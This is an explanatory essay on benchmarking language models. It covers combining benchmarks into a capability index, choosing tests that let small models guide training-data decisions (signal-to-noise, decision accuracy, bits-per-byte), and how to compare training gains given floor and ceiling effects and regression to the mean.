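No single multiple-choice test covers the whole range from Pythia to the newest models, so the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, much as the two-parameter version of item response theory does to each question. It estimates the model abilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes (the counterpart of discrimination) that best fit all the known scores together. On a multiple-choice test, such a curve suits chance-corrected scores better than raw ones, because it falls to zero for weak models.

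The following invented example has an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 4, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy benchmark separates models A and B, and the hard one separates C and D. Models tested on both connect the two scales. B's scores place it 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark must be 4 units harder. This puts A and D on the same scale even if A is tested only on the easy benchmark and D only on the hard one.

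The connection depends on the accuracy of the scores used to make it. An error of 1 percentage point moves the estimated ability by 0.04 units near 50%, but by 0.7 units between 98% and 99%. If the only models tested on both benchmarks scored at the ceiling of one and the floor of the other, the estimated distance between the benchmarks would be mostly guesswork. Faulty answer keys also make the connection less reliable, because when they cap a model's score at 93%, the curve gives too low an estimate of its ability.

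The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. A model trained heavily for mathematics will get a higher index if many of the benchmarks are mathematical, even if it is no better at law or medicine. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that one number describes models fairly well after equal practice, but the published scores in the index come from models whose practice varied widely. Kearns instead proposes separating size from ability. In his statistical model, size helps predict several distinct abilities, which in turn predict the benchmark scores, with allowance for measurement error. This statistical model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit better than an earlier method that extracts abilities from the scores alone.

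## Which benchmarks can guide training decisions made on small models?

Developers can't afford to train a large model on every collection of text they might use, so they usually train a small model on each, test these models, and train the large model on the data that produced the best one. For this to work, the small models must score above the floor, and the test must rank the datasets in the same order for small models as for large ones. A test can meet the first condition and fail the second, since the best data for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

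Checking the second condition requires training the larger models on all the datasets, including those a developer would have rejected. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this on a modest scale in *DataDecide*. They used 25 datasets that differed in their sources, how duplicates were removed and how strictly the text was filtered for quality. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset, using three random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and the order of its training text.

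### How often do small models pick the better dataset?

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of these pairs that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones:

decision accuracy = pairs ranked in the same order / all pairs

Tossing a coin would give a decision accuracy of 50% on average. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ equals 2 × decision accuracy − 1.

DataDecide takes the correct order from the billion-parameter models' cloze accuracy, averaged over the ten OLMES tests and the three seeds. Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly, and training one took about 2% of the compute needed for a billion-parameter model.

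A decision accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong choices in 300. If the errors were spread evenly, the best dataset would lose about five of its 24 comparisons. Most errors probably involve datasets of similar quality, where a wrong choice makes little difference, but decision accuracy counts all errors equally.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. This is somewhat surprising, because extrapolation, unlike a ranking at one size, can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow.

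The ten tests differed greatly in how much compute they needed to rank the datasets usefully. ARC-Easy ranked them fairly reliably with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models used, while HellaSwag needed far more than ARC-Easy. BoolQ ranked them little better than chance until the researchers used checkpoints of the billion-parameter target models themselves. It was also the only test on which these models did not clearly beat a trivial strategy.

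The study's target models are small by current standards, with only about eight times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter models, so the 80% figure may not hold for target models with 30 billion parameters. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that the effects of strict filtering for educational text change with model size, and advises caution in applying small-model results to larger models.

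### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to judge a test without training the large models. They define signal as the spread of scores across models trained with similar compute:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

Noise is the variation between the last few checkpoints of one model:

noise = standard deviation of checkpoint scores / mean checkpoint score

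The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores among models trained on different datasets divided by the variation among the last checkpoints of one model, with both expressed as fractions of the mean score. If models trained on different datasets score from 30% to 36% with a mean of 33%, the signal is 6/33, or 0.18. If the last checkpoints of a model that scores about 33% have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the noise is 0.6/33, or 0.018, and the ratio is 10.

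MMLU and CommonsenseQA show why both signal and noise matter. Their signals were almost the same, at 0.054 and 0.056, but the noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA. When results from models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the order of billion-parameter models, decision accuracy was 89.0% on MMLU and 68.7% on CommonsenseQA.

Across the OLMES tests, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, so it accounted for about 63% of the variation. Signal alone and noise alone were much weaker predictors. The researchers chose their definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which may have slightly inflated the result. The second-best definition, based on the standard deviation of the scores, did almost as well.

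Because the signal uses only the highest and lowest scores, one very bad dataset can make a test look useful. Suppose 24 datasets lead to a score of 40% and the last one to 30%. The signal is 0.25, which looks good, but the test can't rank 276 of the 300 pairs of datasets.

The paper's abstract gives the number of models as 375, but its introduction and appendix give 465. The itemised list in the appendix adds up to 465 when the two large target models are included. Of these, 120 are checkpoints from four training runs, so the number of independently trained models is much smaller.

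### Can part of a test work better than the whole?

Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratio for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added subjects one at a time, starting with the highest ratio. A set of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. That gain is about eight pairs out of 300, so a developer should confirm it on other models before relying on it. The smaller set also covers less of what MMLU is meant to measure.

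Faulty questions may explain some of the low ratios. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would put about seven there on average, and ten or more about 8% of the time.

### Replacing accuracy with bits-per-byte

A small model can become more confident in the right answer without getting any more questions right. Bits-per-byte captures this progress:

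bits-per-byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Lower values of bits per byte are better. The word "iron" takes four bytes, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.08 after the question about Earth's core scores 0.91 bits per byte. If the probability doubles to 0.16, the score falls to 0.66, even if another option is still more probable.

Developers could instead measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that this correlates poorly with benchmark performance. Bits-per-byte is closer to the benchmark because it uses the benchmark's own questions and answers.

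The table compares Heineman and colleagues' results for accuracy and bits-per-byte. The ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters predict the order of those larger models.

| Test | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
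| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |

Bits-per-byte raises the ratio on every test in the table and usually raises decision accuracy too. But part of that improvement comes from changing what the small models have to predict. Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same measure to both sizes, so the 95.0% for ARC-Challenge means bits-per-byte on small models predicts bits-per-byte on large ones. A developer who wants the large model to answer more questions correctly needs to know whether the small models' bits-per-byte predicts the large model's accuracy.

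DataDecide answers that question more directly, because its main comparisons use the large models' accuracy as the target. Measuring the small models by the probability of the answers instead of by accuracy still helped on five of the ten tests. However, the choice of target can matter a lot. On two mathematics tests without answer options, decision accuracy stayed close to 50%, the level expected by chance, when the target was accuracy. It passed 80% only when the researchers also measured the large models by the probability of the correct answer.

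### What bits-per-byte leaves out

Bits-per-byte uses only the probability of the correct answer, although a model's choice also depends on the wrong options. Suppose the correct answer is "iron", and one model gives "iron" a probability of 0.08 and "magma" 0.10, while a second model gives them 0.16 and 0.30. The second model has a better bits-per-byte but favors "magma" by a wider margin. The table shows how the two models score on different measures, assuming that these are the only options and that only bits-per-byte is corrected for length.

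| Measure | Definition | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option is the most probable, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct option | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Total probability | Sum of the probabilities of all options | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Normalised probability | Correct probability / total probability | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Margin | Correct probability − highest wrong probability | −0.02 | −0.14 |
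| Bits-per-byte | Defined above; lower is better | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Magnusson and colleagues compared the first five measures. On most small models, correct probability and total probability gave decisions at least as good as the other three. With these two measures, decision accuracy on some tests was already high for very small models and stayed flat for larger ones. On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, continuous measures like these gave a decision accuracy above 80% with 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model.

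Accuracy, normalised probability and margin all take the wrong options into account. They did worse on very small models but tended to overtake the other two metrics once compute was within a factor of ten of the target. Good results with correct probability at the smallest sizes are therefore not enough reason to keep using it at larger ones.

Total probability works well even though it rewards a model for assigning high probability to wrong answers. The researchers suggest that it shows whether a model was trained on text about the test's subject. The wrong options in a chemistry question are usually chemical terms too, so a model trained on more chemistry will assign higher probability to all the options.

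This may also explain why BoolQ has the highest ratio in the table above with bits-per-byte, but a decision accuracy of only 62.3%. All its answers are "yes" or "no", so bits-per-byte may mainly measure how strongly a model expects one of those two words. That expectation can differ consistently between datasets, which produces a high ratio, without showing which models understood the passage.

### How much does training itself vary?

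The standard errors for comparing models on a test account for the choice of questions, but developers comparing datasets also need to know how much a score would change if they trained the same model again. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, scores from repeated training runs of a model with 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests. If the standard deviation is 2 points and each dataset gets one run, the scores must differ by about 5.5 points for the difference to be significant. With three runs per dataset, the threshold for the difference in average scores falls to about 3.2 points.

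Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, so Heineman and colleagues checked whether the variation between checkpoints of a single run could stand in for the variation between runs. They trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoints can therefore show which tests are noisiest, but they may understate the total variation because all checkpoints of one run share the same starting values.

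Developers can reduce checkpoint noise by averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, which requires no extra training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one billion-parameter model, the ARC-Challenge score varied by up to 1.7 points, so the final checkpoint's score can be unusually high or low. When 60-million-parameter models were used to predict how billion-parameter models would rank in bits-per-byte, averaging five checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. The effect on individual tests was mostly small. Decision accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag, barely changed on MMLU and fell from 79.9% to 79.0% on Social IQa.

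Five checkpoints are often too few to measure the noise accurately. In Heineman and colleagues' data, 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate it to within 20% on most tests.

Heineman and colleagues found that adding questions improved the signal-to-noise ratio of every test they examined up to about 1,000 questions, but some tests gained little beyond that. Checkpoint scores on AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, were noisier than those on 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

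### Four criteria for choosing tests

*FineWeb2* screened 197 candidate tests for nine languages, many of which lack established benchmarks, using results from models with about 1.5 billion parameters trained on existing datasets. It looked for tests whose scores rise steadily, have little noise, exceed chance and rank the datasets consistently.

| Criterion | Formula | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Average Spearman correlation between training step and score | At least 0.5 |
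| Low noise | Mean score / standard deviation across four seeds, averaged over training | At least 20 |
| Scores above chance | (Best final score − chance) / standard deviation across seeds late in training | At least 3 |
| Stable ordering | Average Kendall's τ between rankings at consecutive checkpoints | None |

The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values, so scores that rise quickly at first and slowly later can still have a perfect correlation of 1. The researchers exempted tests with written answers from the noise threshold because these are usually noisier, and they wanted at least one per language. They kept 84 tests.

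FineWeb2's noise criterion divides the average score by the noise, while Heineman and colleagues' ratio divides the spread between models by the noise. A test with a floor effect can therefore pass FineWeb2's noise criterion. If every model guesses on a four-option test, the average score is about 25%, and with a standard deviation of 1 point the ratio is about 25, which passes. The test still fails the third criterion because the distance from chance is zero.

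None of the first three criteria requires the datasets to produce different scores. Suppose scores on a four-option test rise steadily to 35%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, whichever dataset a model has trained on. The test passes all three criteria but can't rank the datasets. The fourth criterion would expose this, but the researchers found no reliable threshold for it and used it only for information.

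The Arabic version of Belebele, a reading test, passed the three thresholds but had an ordering score of only 0.13. Ignoring ties, this means that two datasets kept the same order from one checkpoint to the next only about 57% of the time. The Arabic version of HellaSwag scored 0.97. Both benchmarks are in the final selection, but only HellaSwag gave a stable ranking of the datasets.

Even a stable ranking may change later. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, which describes an earlier version of the method, notes that researchers can't prove in advance that the order after 30 billion tokens will hold after 300 billion. They can only check that it has been stable so far. DataDecide provides stronger evidence because it compares the small models with larger ones.

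The screening has to be repeated for each language. Hugging Face found that a translated test of pronoun references worked well in Russian but failed in French. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, worked in six of seven languages but not in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese versions before finding one that passed, and it was the only one written by native speakers.

### Do steadier scores mean better decisions?

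Developers also have to choose how to run each test, and that choice can reverse the result. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on a different dataset. One evaluation used the cloze format and measured accuracy. Another used answer letters, measured the probability of the correct answer, and combined the scores differently. The two evaluations ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of datasets in opposite orders, and the dataset that came first in one came last in the other.

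To choose between such setups, the researchers applied three criteria, similar to FineWeb2's, to 26 models in four languages. They compared setups that differed in only one respect. For the 2-billion-parameter models, correct probability won 93% of its comparisons with other measures, and accuracy won 6%. The cloze format won 76%, and the letter format won 20%.

These preferences weakened on three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Correct probability won 63% of its comparisons and accuracy won 37%, while the lettered format's win rate rose to 38%. The researchers consider this only suggestive because they tested three models, but it fits the DataDecide result that accuracy becomes more useful as models approach the target size.

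The criteria favour some measures for reasons unrelated to good training decisions. Correct probability has a chance level of zero, so almost any score counts as above chance. It also came out ahead in 92% of comparisons on steady improvement and on stable ordering, but a measure can rise steadily only because a model is getting better at predicting text. The researchers acknowledge that there is no independent standard for the best setup. They did not test larger models trained on the same datasets, which could have shown which of the two Norwegian rankings was right.

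### One suite for small models, another for large ones

A test that works well on small models can become less useful as models improve. Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio at four model sizes, using published models trained with similar compute to measure the signal.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
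| MMLU-Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Social IQa | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

HellaSwag's ratio falls mainly because the models' scores move closer together. MMLU-Pro's ratio changes much less, so MMLU-Pro is more useful than HellaSwag for comparing models with 32 billion parameters.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two suites of benchmarks. The team evaluated models with up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens on an easy suite, which measures bits-per-byte on the correct answers. They evaluated larger models on the main suite, which measures accuracy and includes lettered questions that small models would answer by guessing. The team chose the tests for each suite by examining models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations.

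The team also grouped the tests by ability, because a change to the training data is usually meant to improve a broad skill, such as coding, rather than one benchmark. It used about 23,000 scores from 70 open models to find tests that ranked models similarly, then adjusted the groups by hand. An average over a group is less sensitive to the quirks of a single test.

To reduce noise, the team used more questions from noisy tests and removed some tests. The main suite no longer includes BoolQ, which is consistent with Heineman and colleagues' results. When scored by accuracy, BoolQ had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5, and its decision accuracy was no better than chance.

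Many tests in the main suite still have headroom, but some do not. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 12 models in the report's comparison with 24 to 70 billion parameters score between 35% and 72%. On a lettered version of the reading test SQuAD, ten of them score between 97.4% and 98.2%, so that test adds little to a comparison of the best models.

Repeatedly choosing training data by its effect on the same tests can also produce a model that is good at those tests but less good at others. The Olmo team therefore waited until after Olmo 3's release to run four tests on it, including MMLU-Pro.

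### When few tests survive

Developers working in other languages have fewer tests to choose from. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) presents LilMoo, a small Hindi model. Its developers screened ten Hindi tests using statistics based on those in FineWeb2, and dropped tests whose scores were noisy or did not follow training progress. They kept six: HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA, ARC, MMLU, MILU and Global PIQA.

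The LilMoo team divided the average score by its standard deviation across checkpoints, whereas FineWeb2 compares different seeds at the same point in training. If the LilMoo calculation covers the whole run, it counts improvement as noise. A test on which scores rise evenly from 25% to 55% would get a ratio of about 4.6, while one on which the model keeps guessing, averaging 25% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, would get 50. The team also required scores to rise with training, which guards against choosing the second test.

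*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese models, examines checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, a multilingual model whose training data included some Portuguese. On certain tests, the model needed between 755 billion and more than a trillion tokens to get 5% above the baseline. If a developer trained such a model on only 100 billion tokens of similar data, it would still be at the floor on these tests, whatever change the developer was testing.

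Only three of the Portuguese tests combined a reasonable ratio with scores that rose clearly during training. All three come from Brazilian exams: the national secondary-school exam, university entrance exams and the bar exam. A developer who relied on them alone would tend to choose data that teaches exam subjects and could miss data that improves conversation or everyday reasoning.

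## How can training gains be compared when models start from different scores?

A developer tries a new training method on a small model and a large one, and both gain 3 percentage points on the same four-option test. The small model started at 50% and the large one at 92%. Whether the method helped them equally depends on how the developer measures a gain.

Besides percentage points, developers can use the share of errors removed:

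share of errors removed = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (1 − old accuracy)

They can also use the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The table adds a third model, which starts near chance. The last column calculates the log-odds from chance-corrected scores.

| Gain | Points | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds | Change in chance-corrected log-odds |
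|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% to 29% | 3 | 4% | 0.15 | 1.43 |
| 50% to 53% | 3 | 6% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 92% to 95% | 3 | 38% | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Correcting for chance doesn't affect the share of errors removed, because it multiplies every error rate by the same factor. But it makes the first model's change in log-odds the largest of the three. That model's chance-corrected score quadruples, from 0.013 to 0.053, although its accuracy hardly changes.

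This figure is too unstable to use. If the model had started at 27% instead of 26%, the change would be 0.72, about half as large. At 25% or below, the chance-corrected score is zero or negative and has no log-odds. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 26% will score that low about a quarter of the time. Even on a test as long as MMLU, uncertainty in the starting score alone means the change could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.7.

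### What does each scale assume?

Measuring gains in points gives every additional correct answer the same value, which suits someone who only cares how many questions a model gets right. For someone who has to find and fix the mistakes, the share of errors removed is a better measure, because going from 8 errors per 100 answers to 5 cuts that work by more than a third. But no model can avoid the errors that come from a faulty answer key. If the ceiling is 97%, the model that went from 92% to 95% removed 60% of its avoidable errors, and if the ceiling is 96%, it removed 75%.

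Comparing gains in log-odds assumes that equal gains in ability produce equal changes in log-odds. In the three-parameter version of item response theory, the chance-corrected log-odds for a single question are a(t − b), where t is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Raising t by 0.5 therefore always adds 0.5a. For a whole test, this is exact only if all the questions have the same difficulty and discrimination. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, all with a discrimination of 1. Raising ability by 0.5 adds 0.50 to the log-odds for each question, but it adds only 0.20 to the log-odds for the whole test if the model starts at ability 0, and 0.28 if it starts at ability 3.

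Developers can draw opposite conclusions from the same scores about whether a method helps small or large models more, depending on the scale they use. Suppose a method raises a small model's score from 50% to 56% and a large model's from 90% to 94%. The small model gained more percentage points, 6 against 4. But the large model's error rate fell by 40%, compared with 12% for the small model, and its log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.55, compared with 0.24.

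Statisticians say that a method and model size interact if the method's effect depends on size. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if it disappears on some other scale. In a simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), for example, two variables had additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. Their interaction was not significant in a regression on the logarithm, but it was significant in a regression on the outcome itself.

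Some conclusions hold on every scale that keeps the scores in order. If a method raises a small model's score and lowers a large one's, it does so on all of these scales. One gain is also larger than another on all of them if its range of scores contains the other's, as when one model goes from 50% to 60% and another from 52% to 58%. Comparing models with similar starting scores therefore avoids much of the problem.

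### How the floor and the ceiling create false interactions

Suppose a training method raises every model's ability by 0.5, regardless of size. Four models take a test of four-option questions, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Model | Ability before training | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | −3 | 28.6% | 30.7% | 2.1 points |
| 2 | −1 | 45.2% | 53.3% | 8.1 points |
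| 3 | 1 | 79.8% | 86.3% | 6.5 points |
| 4 (largest) | 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 1.4 points |

The test compresses gains at the floor and at the ceiling, so a developer who tested only models 1 and 2 would conclude that the method works better on larger models, while one who tested only models 3 and 4 would conclude the opposite.

Significance tests can make the mistake more convincing. With 1,000 questions and independent scores, the gains of models 2 and 3 are significant and those of models 1 and 4 are not. This doesn't show that the method works only on medium-sized models. To show that two gains differ, the developer has to test the difference between them. Even a significant difference in points may disappear when the scores are converted to another scale.

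Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, applied standard statistical tests to simulated data with floor and ceiling effects. The floor and ceiling effects hid real interactions and real effects of single variables. The F-test, which researchers commonly use to look for interactions, also identified the wrong effects in several cases. Transforming the data often helped, but only if the transformation matched how the scores were compressed. Log-odds worked well for one of the simulated distributions, and a plain logarithm for two others.

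No transformation can recover information that is missing from the test results. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated test-takers whose ability increased until about a quarter of them answered every question correctly. The rank correlation measuring how well the test ordered the top fifth fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. Switching to a bounded ability scale made almost no difference, because test-takers with perfect scores have identical answers.

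### Why low scores tend to rise without any training

A model with an unusually low score is often less able than the others, but it has usually been unlucky too. It probably won't be as unlucky next time, so its score should rise. This is regression to the mean. If r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models, then

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

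Suppose the average score is 60% and the correlation between first and second scores, r, is 0.5. A model that scored 50% should then score about 55% on a second test, even without training. A developer who trained the model between the tests could mistake those 5 points for the effect of the training. Scores also tend to rise on a second test when a developer picks the benchmarks on which a model did worst, or starts from a checkpoint that happened to score low, since Heineman and colleagues found that scores vary between checkpoints.

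Bad luck on the first test lowers a model's starting score and raises its apparent gain by the same amount, so starting scores and gains will be negatively correlated even if training helps every model equally.

Selecting individual questions makes the problem worse, because each one provides so little data. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt 60 competition mathematics problems 128 times each, then repeated the test without training the model in between. In the first test, the model failed every attempt at 25 of the problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once, so a common measure of newly acquired ability would count it as having "expanded" to 28% of the problems it had previously failed.

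Regression to the mean can occur even if a model always gives the same answers. For *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), Schröder trained Qwen3-4B to predict the output of short computer programs. The exam contained 889 programs whose output the model had failed to predict in four attempts. Before training, it got 12 right under the final test settings, and a repeat gave identical results. After one round of training, four versions of the model got between 92 and 131 right. But on a new exam of 2,340 programs, which Schröder had not selected for failure, the average score rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Training changes some answers even if it doesn't improve the model overall, and on questions the model has already failed, those changes can raise the score but hardly lower it. Two further rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 percentage points on the new exam.

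Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found the same pattern in both directions when he asked two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Among questions the older version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got reliably worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got reliably worse and none reliably improved. This was partly unavoidable because a question that starts near 0% has almost no room to fall. Cacioli also excluded questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right, so any remaining question that started at 0% must have improved. These results are therefore not enough to show that an update mainly helps with hard questions.

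Limited headroom can also produce a real negative correlation between starting score and gain. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) averaged the gains from eight training runs of one small mathematics model. On problems that the original model solved more than half the time, the correlation between starting success rate and gain was −0.79. On harder problems, it was only 0.11 to 0.14.

Duan also points out that subtracting the same noisy starting score from every run can make the runs appear to agree. When he used separate starting measurements, the estimated maximum correlation between any predictor and the gains fell from 0.89 to 0.80. To guard against regression to the mean, researchers can likewise select models, benchmarks or questions using one set of results and measure the starting score with another. They can also run the same tests on an untrained copy of the model.

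### Do models with more headroom gain more?

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, compared gains across 15 combinations of three multimodal models and five multiple-choice benchmarks about sound, music and video. They added small modules to each model and trained only these, first on questions grouped by the brain network that was most active in people watching the same video, and then on half of each benchmark. They tested the models on the other half.

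Scores rose in all 15 cases, by between 0.6 and 12.0 points. Starting scores ranged from 53.8% to 89.4%, and gains were larger where the starting score was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.82. To check whether regression to the mean could explain this pattern, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the true gain was always the same. The simulated correlations averaged only about −0.10, and correlations as extreme as −0.82 were very rare (P = 0.0004). Chance variation in the starting scores is therefore not a plausible explanation.

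In a regression on headroom and the number of test questions, the size of the effect depended mainly on headroom, with a standardized coefficient of 0.56 against 0.19 for the number of questions. The strength of the evidence depended on the number of questions (0.88) and hardly at all on headroom (−0.06). A small P value is therefore a poor guide to how large a gain is. For example, one model with the pretrained modules beat a version with randomly initialised modules by 5.3 points on 571 questions, with a P value of 0.004. Another model led by only 3.1 points, but on 2,203 questions, and its P value was 0.0000002.

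The relationship between a model's starting score and its gain depends heavily on how the gain is measured. In the study's published scores, the rank correlation between the two is −0.82 when gain is measured in points, about −0.53 in log-odds and about −0.23 as the share of errors removed. There is little evidence on the share-of-errors scale that models with lower starting scores benefited more.

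Zhang and colleagues argue that headroom affects more than the raw gains, because the pretrained modules' lead over the random ones also shrank as starting scores rose. The starting score isn't used to calculate that lead, so errors in it can't create the pattern. But a ceiling compresses the difference between any two high scores, including those of the pretrained and random modules. The ratio of the two versions' gains had no detectable relationship with the starting score.

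The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of headroom. Benchmarks with more headroom tended to have more questions (a rank correlation of 0.90). The researchers used half of each benchmark for training, so these benchmarks also provided more training data, which could explain some of the larger gains. Most results come from a single training run, and the researchers used adapted parts of some benchmarks, including only 350 of 10,819 questions from one. No model started near chance, so the study did not measure gains at the floor.

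### What should a report of a gain contain?

Suppose training raises a model from 84% to 88% on 1,000 four-option questions. The trained model answers 60 questions correctly that it got wrong before, and gets 20 wrong that it had answered correctly. An audit of the answer key puts the ceiling at 97%. A full report would give these figures:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 84% |
| Chance level | 25% |
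| Estimated ceiling | 97% |
| Gain, with 95% paired interval | 4 points (2.2 to 5.8) |
| Share of errors removed | 25% |
| Share of avoidable errors removed | 31% |
| Change in chance-corrected log-odds | 0.35 |

The chance level and the ceiling show whether the test had room to register a gain. If the model started near chance, the developer should leave out the chance-corrected log-odds and say that the test may have been too hard to measure the effect. A developer who claims that the method helps one model more than another should also give an interval for the difference between their gains and say whether that difference has the same sign on every scale.
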